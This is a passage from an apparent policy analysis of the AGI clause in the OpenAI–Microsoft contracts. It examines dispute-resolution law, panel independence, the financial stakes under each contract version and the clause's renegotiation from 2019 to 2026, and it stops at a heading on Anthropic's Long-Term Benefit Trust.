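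The closest analogy to an AGI panel comes from the drug industry. Bristol-Myers Squibb bought the biotechnology company Padlock for $150 million and promised up to $450 million more if milestones were reached. Of this, $50 million would be due when Bristol-Myers Squibb began the first clinical trial of a qualifying product. In 2023 it started testing an antibody that Padlock's former owners believed was derived from one of theirs. Bristol-Myers Squibb replied that the antibody did not qualify because it would not infringe the relevant patents.

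The contract in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Bristol-Myers Squibb Co* referred disputes over what qualified as reaching the milestone to an "Expert", a "disinterested individual" with scientific, technical and regulatory expertise. The Expert had 30 days from appointment to decide whether the milestone had occurred, normally from documents alone. Winston (2025) held that this person was an arbitrator, because they had to interpret defined terms, both sides could present their case, and the result could make one side liable for millions. The parties had also specified elsewhere in the contract that an accounting firm would act "as an expert and not as an arbitrator", so they knew how to ask for an expert determination. Winston dismissed the claims for payment because they belonged in arbitration, and paused a claim that the company had manipulated its patents in bad faith.

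A court may also treat someone as an expert even though the contract uses the language of arbitration. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes an August 2026 decision about the sale of a video-monitoring business. The contract called an accountant's finding an "arbitration award", but the court treated the accountant as an expert because the job was confined to accounting questions.

A Delaware court could not have told from the phrase "independent expert panel" what kind of panel OpenAI and Microsoft had created. If the panel could make only an expert determination, it could measure how well a system performed, but a court would probably have to decide what the definition of AGI meant. Mondaq's *Calculation or interpretation* describes a dispute over which products counted towards a company's recurring revenue, in which a Delaware court ruled that a disagreement about the definition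 fell outside the accountant's role. Since the hardest arguments about AGI concern words such as "most" and "work", the companies might have ended up in court before going to the panel.

Arbitration would resolve all the issues in one proceeding, but AI researchers would be deciding questions of contract law with almost no chance of correction. Daily Journal's *Delaware courts reliance on non-legal experts for dispute resolution is concerning* raises the same objection to accountants, who may end up settling basic questions of Delaware law. A drafter who wants arbitration can reduce the problem by putting a retired judge on the panel with the technical members. For either kind of panel, Wachtell Lipton advises stating whether the decision-makers act as experts or arbitrators, who decides what falls within their authority, which terms they may interpret and what remedies they may grant.

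Even a clear clause may not produce a quick answer. The Padlock owners sued in December 2024, and it took until the end of September 2025 to establish who would hear their claims for payment. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (Traynor, 2026), the contract gave an accountant 30 days to calculate a payment. The accountant took about 16 months after being hired, and the last appeal ended more than four years after the seller sued.

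Anyone applying these cases to the OpenAI–Microsoft contract needs to check first which state's law governs it. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, but companies can usually choose another state's law for a commercial contract, and the 2019 and 2025 agreements may have made different choices. The choice matters because states disagree on whether to distinguish experts from arbitrators. Laster cites a survey in which 24 states still did, 22 had stopped and four were unclear. Federal appeals courts have also split on whether an expert determination counts as arbitration under federal law.

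### Can a panel be both expert and independent?

Few people know enough about the most advanced AI systems to judge them, and many of those who do have ties to the companies that build them. A former employee may own shares, a professor may depend on a company for computing power, and a researcher at a rival developer may want OpenAI's claim to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* says that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision, with no public standards or independent oversight.

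One reply is that the law doesn't require certifiers to have no ties to the industry. In the *Fortis* case, Stillfront had bought the video-game company Kixeye for $90 million plus up to $30 million more if earnings were high enough. The contract required an accounting firm with no "material relationship" to either side. The parties chose Jeffrey Katz of BDO, who awarded the seller nothing. The seller's representative then objected that Stillfront's law firm had tried to hire BDO for unrelated work soon after BDO took on the dispute, in emails copied to Katz. Traynor let the award stand. A court would overturn it only for an undisclosed relationship "powerfully suggestive of bias", and the lower court had observed that such firms were "repeat players" who often meet in this kind of work.

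An AGI panel's decision might survive a challenge even if its members knew people at both companies, but surviving a challenge is a low standard for a decision worth billions. A drafter can set a higher one by barring members from owning shares in AI companies, or from working for either party for several years afterwards, though each restriction shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

Much of the work of certifying a milestone doesn't require AI specialists. Labour economists can judge which work is economically valuable, and people who manage accountants or customer-service staff can judge whether a system does those jobs better. AI specialists are needed mainly to check that the tests are fair, for example, that the system hadn't seen the questions in training. They could run the tests and report the results to the certifying panel without voting.

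The parties can also balance biases they cannot remove, by each choosing one panel member and having those two choose a chair. That should be good enough for a commercial contract, where OpenAI and Microsoft want opposite answers and each will scrutinize the other's choice. It protects the public much less, because both companies might prefer to avoid a finding that AGI has arrived. If a trigger exists to protect outsiders, someone other than the companies should choose at least some of the panel and be able to ask it for a ruling.

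## Setting what changes hands: the OpenAI–Microsoft terms

Two companies will fight harder over whether AGI has arrived when more depends on the answer. With each version of the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, a finding that it had arrived would have changed less. At first, Microsoft would have lost OpenAI's most valuable technology altogether. Under the October 2025 agreement, it would have kept the technology but lost several advantages that came with it. Since April 2026, such a finding would apparently have little or no effect on Microsoft's rights.

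### Before October 2025: AGI outside the licence

In the early versions, AGI marked the limit of what Microsoft had licensed. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, which draws on OpenAI's own description of its structure, reports that AGI technology fell outside "IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". (IP is intellectual property.)

That left it unclear whether Microsoft would keep its rights to the older models. On a narrow reading, it would have kept them and its share of what those models earned. Willison reads the clause more widely and describes Microsoft's commercial rights as "null and void" once OpenAI achieved AGI. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* likewise reports that OpenAI could stop giving Microsoft access to its models. The narrow reading is more favorable to Microsoft, but the advantage might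 not have lasted, since customers would probably have moved to the more capable AGI system and left Microsoft with rights to products that few people wanted.

Accounts also differ on whether Microsoft's licence was exclusive. Thurrott calls Microsoft's access non-exclusive, while OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 announcement that exclusive rights would "continue".

The contract also kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until 2030, according to The Decoder. Microsoft therefore depended on OpenAI for a technology that OpenAI could withhold.

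### October 2025: separate consequences

The October 2025 agreement replaced this single large loss with several smaller ones. Microsoft's exclusivity would last "until Artificial General Intelligence". Until then, nobody else could license the same IP, and customers could connect their software to OpenAI's models by API only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

This exclusivity already had gaps. OpenAI could sell products other than APIs through any cloud, and could give US national security agencies API access on any cloud. In their joint statement of February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft described Azure's exclusivity as covering "stateless" APIs, which keep no record of earlier requests. AGI would have ended that exclusivity, but Microsoft could have kept selling the APIs in competition with others. The companies did not say whether "until AGI" meant until OpenAI declared it or until the expert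 panel verified it.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would now include models made after AGI. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. But the rights to post-AGI models came "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not explain. If this phrase allowed OpenAI to withhold a model until it was satisfied with Microsoft's safeguards, the companies could have had much the same dispute over access without mentioning AGI.

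The revenue share was due to last until the panel verified AGI. It also covered OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies, so OpenAI could not avoid it by selling through Amazon. The announcement gave no final date, so if the panel never verified AGI, OpenAI would apparently have had to keep paying indefinitely.

AGI would not have affected Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI or OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, both of which were large even compared with the revenue share. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded that amount from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026. OpenAI's quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion after that year ended, so 20 percent of its revenue for the year was less than $8 billion. If Microsoft recorded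 the share as OpenAI earned the revenue, at least two-thirds of the $24.1 billion came from other arrangements, presumably mostly cloud computing.

### Research IP

The agreement also divided OpenAI's technology into two categories. The first, research IP, meant "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft would lose this part on verification or after 2030. The second included a model's architecture (the design of its network), its weights (the numbers that training produces), the code for running and fine-tuning it, and IP related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft's rights to this category did not depend on AGI.

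A company with only the second category can run OpenAI's latest model, sell access to it and adapt it for hospitals or law firms. It would struggle to build the next model, because it couldn't tell from the finished one how OpenAI chose the training data or which experiments failed. Losing research IP would therefore have done little immediate damage to Microsoft's sales, but it would have hurt Microsoft later, as it tried to train its own models without knowing OpenAI's newer methods.

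In notes on the agreement, Lockwood finds the distinction between the two categories unclear. OpenAI gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, but also said that research IP did not include weights or architecture. The example implies that Microsoft would lose the whole of a model used only by OpenAI's researchers once the panel verifies AGI, while the exclusions imply that Microsoft would keep the weights and could run it.

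This could matter a lot because the first AGI might well be an internal system. OpenAI may find the automated researcher it is trying to build more useful for its own research than as a product to sell to competitors. The word "intended" also seems to let OpenAI choose a model's category by deciding what the model is for. A drafter could use a test that depends less on the developer's plans, such as treating any model as a product once the developer has used it for six months, whether or not customers have access.

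### The compute thresholds and the open-weight criteria

Two smaller conditions in the October 2025 agreement also depended on how powerful a model was. In one, the agreement newly allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI had been declared, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", where compute means the computing power used in training. Ticong reads the thresholds as upper limits. Tom's Hardware also thought Microsoft would have to limit its models, but found the wording "not entirely clear".

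The companies published no figure for the thresholds, which they described only as much larger than "the size of systems used to train leading models today". This wording suggests a limit on the number of chips or the power they draw. Unlike a limit on total calculations, a limit of that kind would let Microsoft train for twice as long on the same machines. The companies also did not say whether exceeding the limit would have put Microsoft in breach of contract or only ended its right to use OpenAI's IP in that model.

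To enforce the thresholds, OpenAI would also have had to show that a Microsoft model used OpenAI's IP. That could be difficult, since Microsoft works with OpenAI's technology alongside its own, and engineers can carry methods in their heads from one project to another. On Microsoft's (2026) earnings call in April, Nadella described "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve products and cut costs, shortly after listing new models from Microsoft's own MAI series.

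Of the published terms, only the thresholds would have changed in Microsoft's favour if OpenAI had declared AGI. They would have lapsed before the panel ruled, so OpenAI had some reason not to make a doubtful declaration.

The other condition concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI could now release them if they "meet requisite capability criteria". It probably needed Microsoft's agreement because of the exclusive licence. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model, so exclusive rights to it are worth very little.

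The companies disclosed neither the criteria nor who applies them. The criteria most likely set a ceiling, allowing OpenAI to release the weights only of models weaker than those it sells. That would protect Microsoft's sales and would also be cautious on safety, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The ceiling would have to rise over time, because one fixed at the level of the best models of October 2025 would soon keep OpenAI from publishing anything competitive. A ceiling set one generation behind OpenAI's best model would rise automatically, but the companies would have to agree on what counts as a generation. A mistake in applying these criteria would affect a single release, so the companies could apply them more quickly and less formally than a test for AGI.

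### April 2026: fixed dates and a cap

Under the April 2026 amendment, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell access to the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). New products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to, and OpenAI can sell everything through any cloud.

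OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The rate is still 20 percent, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* quotes Nadella telling investors that Microsoft has a frontier model "royalty-free" until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it".

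The companies have not disclosed the cap. Reuters cited a report by The Information that put it at $38 billion, but Reuters could not verify the figure.

*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) concludes that the "until AGI" condition has gone. That is clearly right for the payments, and exclusivity has ended anyway. But the phrase about technology progress applies only to the payments, and the companies did not mention research IP in April, so Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential methods might still end when AGI is verified. The companies also did not mention the compute thresholds or the open-weight criteria, though Microsoft has less reason to object to open-weight releases now that its licence is not exclusive.

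### AGI in mid-2028 under each version

Suppose OpenAI declares AGI on 1 July 2028, and the panel verifies it the same day under the October 2025 terms. Assume OpenAI's revenue is $35 billion in 2026, $65 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in each of the following three years, and that it owes Microsoft 20 percent of this revenue. OpenAI then owes $7 billion for 2026, $13 billion for 2027 and $10 billion for the first half of 2028, a total of $30 billion by the date of verification. If the payments continued without a cap, it would owe another $50 billion by the end of 2030.

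Under the terms in force before October 2025, Microsoft has no right to the new system or to any share of its revenue. On the wide reading of the clause, Microsoft also has to remove OpenAI's older models from its products, and it loses the whole $50 billion. On the narrow reading, it keeps the older models. If they still bring in 30 percent of OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft receives $6 billion a year from them, or $15 billion by the end of 2030. Microsoft also has to wait at least another 18 months before it can start building a replacement, unless the ban on building its own AGI lapses when OpenAI reaches AGI first.

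Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft can use and sell the AGI system for another four and a half years, unless OpenAI has kept it as an internal research model. Microsoft loses its exclusivity and the $50 billion, and its access to research IP ends two and a half years early. OpenAI may still owe Microsoft payments for earlier years, because the agreement spread them over a longer period and the companies did not say whether verification would cancel those still outstanding. Microsoft also recovers part of its loss as a shareholder. Its 27 percent stake gains roughly $2.7 billion in value for every $10 billion that OpenAI no longer has to pay, ignoring tax and later dilution.

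Under the April 2026 amendment, the arrival of AGI does not change the licence or the payments. If the cap is $38 billion and counts everything OpenAI owes from January 2026, OpenAI would have $8 billion left to pay after AGI arrives and would finish paying in late November 2028. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) also forecasts that OpenAI will reach the cap around 2028. If the cap is $60 billion, OpenAI would have $30 billion left to pay after AGI arrives.

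| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to the AGI system | None | Through 2032, with safety guardrails | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Ends, if the licence was exclusive | Ends | Already gone |
| Confidential research methods | Lost for AGI, perhaps for everything | Lost two and a half years early | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Perhaps banned until 2030 | Allowed, without compute thresholds | Allowed; thresholds not mentioned |
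| Payments on revenue from July 2028 to the end of 2030 | $0 to $15 billion | $0 | $8 billion, if the cap is $38 billion |

On these assumptions, OpenAI pays $8 billion more under the April 2026 terms than under the October 2025 terms if AGI arrives in mid-2028, and $42 billion less if AGI does not arrive by the end of 2030. The April terms are cheaper for OpenAI unless the panel would have verified AGI before late November 2028. PitchBook considers the cap essential to OpenAI's finances. It calculates that without the cap, the company could not start generating cash before its infrastructure bills peak.

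### Why an all-or-nothing loss is risky

How much leverage OpenAI could gain from a weak claim of AGI depended on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Suppose the licence is worth $100 billion to Microsoft and the revenue share another $50 billion, and both end if the certifier finds that OpenAI has reached AGI. If OpenAI has a 10 percent chance of persuading the certifier, Microsoft's expected loss is $15 billion, and it could reasonably give up several billion to get OpenAI to drop the claim. If the finding affects only research methods worth $5 billion, the expected loss is $500 million, and Microsoft can more easily let the certifier decide.

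The October 2025 agreement protected most of the licence from a finding of AGI, but the whole revenue share still depended on the panel's decision.

The companies could have reduced the revenue share in steps. If the rate fell from 20 to 15 percent on verification, and by another five points on each anniversary, OpenAI would pay $27.5 billion between July 2028 and the end of 2030. The finding would cost Microsoft $22.5 billion instead of $50 billion. That is still a large sum, but both companies would have less reason to go to court.

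Splitting up the consequences also has drawbacks, because each separate term needs its own definition. The October 2025 agreement created several questions that people could dispute, such as whether a model is for internal use and whether Microsoft built it with OpenAI's IP. Those disputes would usually be smaller than one over AGI, but there could be more of them.

Lower stakes also tend to mean less protection for the public. If the original clause was meant to keep AGI from ending up with a single profit-driven company, it could no longer do that once Microsoft had rights to AGI models through 2032. A drafter with that aim has to make something important depend on the finding, and so needs a certifier who can withstand heavy pressure. The drafter can reduce the pressure by scheduling payments for fixed dates, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in April 2026, and making only the right to deploy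 the system depend on the finding. The parties would still have strong reasons to dispute the finding, because control of such a system would be very valuable in itself.

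## Renegotiating the clause: OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the AGI clause in 2023 and again in October 2025, then dropped most or all of it in April 2026. Each time, the outcome depended on what each company needed and what it could refuse the other. Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, and the exhibits GeekWire reviewed are a partial record filed to support his case. Evidence about the 2025 dispute over the clause itself comes mainly from press reports.

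### 2019: a distant milestone and an immediate veto

In 2017 Microsoft turned down OpenAI's request for computing power for a video-game project, which one executive called a "non-starter" at the price, and OpenAI went to Google instead. By June 2019 Microsoft was more interested. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had compared its ability to train models with Google's and "got very, very worried". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work in-house, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's research on language models was more promising. OpenAI needed money for computing.

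Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, and got exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence. OpenAI kept AGI out of the licence. Microsoft probably saw this exclusion as a small concession. The Decoder reports that "everyone laughed at" the clause at the time, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected most of the money to come from selling OpenAI cloud computing.

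Microsoft also got a veto over major decisions at OpenAI's for-profit arm, which turned out to matter more. According to a June 2019 OpenAI memo described by GeekWire, "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and payouts to partners, needed approval from a majority of the arm's limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the money, so no majority was possible without it. If its contribution was the full $1 billion, the other partners together had put in about $176 million.

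So OpenAI could cut Microsoft off at a milestone that most people thought was far away, while Microsoft could block OpenAI's reorganization at any time.

### 2021 to 2023: more money, and a shaken board

The companies closed a second deal for up to $2 billion in March 2021. During the negotiations, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money". Microsoft did not disclose the investment until January 2023.

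By then OpenAI needed much more. Mira Murati, who later became its chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told staff they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. Talks on the next round began in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and ended in January 2023 with a $10 billion investment. Nadella later testified that Microsoft could have lost this money and that he wanted to protect it, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The AGI clause reportedly gained a profit test, with Microsoft approving the method of calculation. This fits Nadella's aim, but his reported testimony does not mention the test, so the connection is an inference.

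According to Nadella, Microsoft supplied $13 billion, custom-built supercomputers and cloud services across the three deals, and let OpenAI keep selling its own technology despite Microsoft's exclusive licence. In return, Microsoft received the licence, OpenAI's know-how and a share of OpenAI's profits. It could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees, which should have helped it judge how close OpenAI was to AGI. But Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired to lead its own AI work, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what it owed.

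In November 2023 the nonprofit board, which had the power to declare AGI, fired Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision minutes before Altman did. Within days Microsoft set up a subsidiary to employ him and offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy the company.

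The board reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had fired him left. Text messages in the court record show Altman asking Nadella and Scott about possible replacements. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "Strong strong no". GeekWire describes their influence as "something closer to a shadow veto". Microsoft's money and job offers gave it a say in who could declare AGI, though it had no contractual right to choose those people.

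### 2025: Microsoft withholds its approval

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure. It wanted to become a more conventional company that could raise money on ordinary terms and eventually list its shares. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but that its approval rights over "Major Decisions" covered the conversion, so OpenAI could not convert without Microsoft's consent.

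Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI also had a deadline. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025.

According to The Decoder's summary of a report in The Information, OpenAI wanted approval for the conversion and a reduction in the 20 percent revenue share. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its technology rights beyond 2030, when they were due to expire. OpenAI refused to drop the clause. The companies discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have kept the clause's structure but moved the milestone further away.

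Microsoft threatened to let the talks stall, which would have hurt OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing while preserving Microsoft's rights to revenue and profits. But stalling also carried a risk for Microsoft, because the old clause would have stayed in force and OpenAI's board could still have declared AGI. Declaring AGI was risky for OpenAI too, because it would probably have started a fight with the one company whose signature it needed before the end of the year. OpenAI was also rumoured to be considering accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour.

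Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A lower valuation favored Microsoft because it was exchanging a capped claim on profits for shares. A hypothetical $50 billion claim would convert into 33 percent of a company valued at $150 billion but only 14 percent of one valued at $353 billion.

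The companies signed a memorandum on 11 September that gave them 45 days to agree on final terms. It set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent, which later funding diluted to 27 percent.

### October 2025: approval in exchange for a weaker clause

The conversion closed on 28 October 2025, two days after the 45-day period ended. OpenAI put Microsoft's support for the conversion first in its announcement, ahead of all the commercial terms. The conversion also had to satisfy Delaware's attorney general, whose office issued a "statement of no objection", Fortune (2025) reports.

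Microsoft got most of what it had reportedly asked for. Its rights to models and products ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI, and OpenAI's board could no longer decide by itself whether AGI had been reached. The conversion also removed the cap on Microsoft's investment returns, according to Piedmont Exedra. At the $500 billion valuation the deal implied, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested.

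OpenAI got its conversion and SoftBank's money, but apparently no cut in the revenue share. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. OpenAI used that freedom six days later to sign a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

The companies did not say what each concession was given in exchange for. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI weakened the clause partly to win Microsoft's approval, since press reports had linked the two earlier in the year. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and nobody outside the talks knows how much that purchase contributed to winning the approval.

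### February 2026: Amazon invests

On 27 February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, part of it subject to conditions. OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon would also become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents.

OpenAI needed the money and the chips, while Microsoft needed its investors to believe that its exclusive rights still had value. The joint statement the two companies published the same day addressed both needs. It described deals like Amazon's as "always contemplated under our agreements" and listed the rights Microsoft kept, including the AGI terms. For example, Amazon would distribute Frontier, but Microsoft would continue to host it.

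The statement left room for a dispute. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to host "stateless" APIs, and the main product OpenAI planned to build with Amazon was called the Stateful Runtime Environment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) describes the product as a way for developers to manage the data that AI agents use. The name suggests OpenAI and Amazon designed it to fall outside Microsoft's rights. But an agent still has to send requests to a model, and the companies could easily have disagreed about which requests were stateless.

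Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have come close to a lawsuit. EcomCrew's *Microsoft Drops Exclusive Rights to OpenAI, Clearing Path for Amazon and Google* cites a March Financial Times report that Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but never sued.

Microsoft had good reason to hesitate, because a lawsuit could have scared off OpenAI's other investors and made it harder for OpenAI to pay for what it had ordered. Microsoft had recently told investors that its backlog of cloud orders was $625 billion and that 45 percent of it, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI.

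### April 2026: the clause ends

The companies announced their amendment on 27 April, two months after stating that nothing had changed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in return, stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resold. The same day, Amazon's chief executive said that OpenAI's models would reach Amazon's cloud customers within weeks.

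OpenAI also gave up the chance that AGI would end its revenue-share payments to Microsoft early, and Microsoft accepted a cap on the total. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) cites The Information's view that the cap could help OpenAI pitch to investors before a public offering.

The amendment appeared on the day jury selection began in Musk's lawsuit, but neither company connected the two events.

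Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI and $6 billion that OpenAI still owed Microsoft on 30 June, according to Prior. By then Microsoft was OpenAI's licensee, supplier, creditor and shareholder, so it stood to lose a good deal if OpenAI failed, whatever happened to the licence.

### Why both sides could prefer to drop it

Microsoft and OpenAI gave only general reasons for the amendment, writing that "greater predictability" would help them build AI platforms while leaving both free to pursue other opportunities. More specific explanations depend partly on inference.

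| Reason to drop the clause | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft could suddenly lose access to new models | Microsoft reportedly sought the clause's removal in 2025. Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to its decision to invest. | Strong for 2025. Weaker for April 2026, since Microsoft already had rights to AGI models through 2032. |
| OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds | The amendment allows it, and Amazon announced sales the same day. | The aim is clear. That OpenAI gave up the clause to achieve it is an inference. |
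| OpenAI wanted terms that investors could price | Reuters relays a report that the cap could help before an offering. PitchBook considers the cap essential to OpenAI's finances. | An inference from what the terms do. |
| Both wanted to avoid a fight over the expert panel | Both executives had publicly doubted that AGI was a useful milestone. | An inference. |

Alex Heath makes the second argument in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*. He writes that computing power from companies such as Amazon was "clearly worth more than whatever AGI meant" to OpenAI. That is plausible, but October's agreement had already let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere. OpenAI still lacked the right to sell its APIs through other clouds, and Amazon probably valued that right more than a contract to supply chips.

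Investors have difficulty estimating what OpenAI will owe Microsoft if the payments depend on when AGI is verified. Suppose OpenAI would owe $10 billion a year from 2028 through 2030 unless a panel verifies AGI at the start of 2028. An investor who puts the chance of that at 50 percent expects OpenAI to pay $15 billion, while one who puts it at 10 percent expects $27 billion. They disagree by $12 billion even if they agree on everything else about the business, and neither can check the other's estimate. With fixed dates and a cap, both can work out the most that OpenAI will owe.

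Microsoft also needed OpenAI less than before. Earlier that April it had released its own models for generating images and transcribing speech, and it was working with Anthropic. Wes Miller, an analyst whom Foley quotes, suspected both companies were acknowledging that neither was clearly in the lead any more. He also thought the change might distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in.

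### What was the clause for?

People have read the clause as a protection for the nonprofit's mission, a bargaining tool, and a drafting defect that grew more expensive over time.

The first reading fits 2019 best. A nonprofit board that owed nothing to investors could, by its own finding, cut off Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, from the most powerful technology OpenAI ever built. OpenAI announced this limit when it referred to "pre-AGI technologies". *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* gives the clause's purpose as preventing commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities. The finance columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined in 2023 that OpenAI's board would pay investors their capped return and go back to serving humanity, and that the investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to it. OpenAI also seems to have been defending a principle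 in 2025, when it refused to drop the clause even though it badly needed Microsoft's approval.

Later evidence weakens this reading. The clause depended on a board willing to invoke it, and in 2023 Microsoft helped screen that board's new members. According to The Next Web, Nadella said in court that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and he could not name any grants or research it had produced. He may not have known, but a nonprofit that intended to take charge of AGI would have needed staff.

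The October 2025 terms are stronger evidence. OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to AGI models in exchange for a new corporate structure, new investors and more freedom to do business. The only published term that clearly protected anyone else was an unexplained reference to "appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could reply that a developer without money or computing power would never build AGI, and so could not share its benefits. That may be right, but it is a reason to give up the protection and doesn't show that the protection survived.

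The second reading explains 2025 well. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* had already noted that the board's power to declare AGI could let OpenAI leave the contract or give it leverage to renegotiate. During the dispute, Altman suggested that AGI was within sight, which made the threat of a declaration more credible. In August, a month before the memorandum, he called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. A company that saw the clause mainly as something to trade might well say both things.

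But the leverage that the clause gave OpenAI in 2025 doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote it for that purpose. A threat that nobody takes seriously is a poor bargaining tool, and in 2019 OpenAI got its money by accepting a veto that later gave Microsoft the stronger bargaining position. The published exhibits also don't show OpenAI threatening to declare AGI unless Microsoft gave way. Altman may have meant both remarks sincerely, since someone can expect very capable AI soon and still find the label "AGI" unhelpful.

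On the third reading, the companies agreed on a vague milestone because it seemed remote and then had to keep repairing it as the stakes grew. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire. At a 20 percent share, the yearly payments that could depend on a finding of AGI would have grown from $400 million to more than $4 billion, while the finding became more likely. The companies added a profit test, then a panel, which Heath thought looked like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit", and then removed the condition from the payments.

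This account is weak because a term can be a defect for one side and an asset for the other. OpenAI fought to keep the clause in 2025, so it presumably did not see it as a mistake then. By April 2026 it had already traded away the most valuable part, Microsoft's exclusion from AGI models. It still had a chance to end the payments early, but only if it convinced a panel that might take months and still say no. A guaranteed cap on the payments was worth more to a company preparing to sell shares.

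The record therefore best supports the first reading for the clause's beginning and the third for its end. In 2019, OpenAI probably meant to keep AGI out of a single company's hands. But the right it held was worth billions to Microsoft, and over seven years OpenAI traded it away for things it needed and only Microsoft could give.

### Amending a promise without the people it was for

The public had no part in the renegotiation. The clause was a term in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, so they could change it whenever they both agreed. They did not have to publish a draft, wait for comments or show that the public would be no worse off.

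OpenAI and Microsoft also often did not have to disclose what they had agreed. The public learned of the 2021 investment almost two years after it was made, and knows about the 2023 profit test only through a leak. The 2019 contract became public because Musk sued, and by then the companies had replaced its main terms.

The nonprofit board was the closest thing the public had to a representative. It controlled OpenAI, owed its duty to the mission, and could have blocked any amendment to the contract. But it was also responsible for a company that needed the conversion and the money that came with it. To insist on keeping the clause in 2025, the directors would have had to risk SoftBank's investment for a power they had never used.

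Musk's trial did not test whether OpenAI was entitled to make that trade. The Information reported that the judge barred both sides from discussing the dangers of AGI in detail, telling them the case was about a breach of charitable trust. The jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

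## Phasing in board seats: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic passed the funding milestone in its certificate within a year of adopting it, whereas nobody certified the AGI milestone in OpenAI's contracts. From November 2024 the Trust had the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors. It did not elect that majority until 17 months later, and one of those directors resigned about a month after that, so Trust-elected directors no longer made up a majority of those in office. The trigger worked much as the drafters intended, and most of the difficulties arose in filling the seats.

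### How the phase-in works

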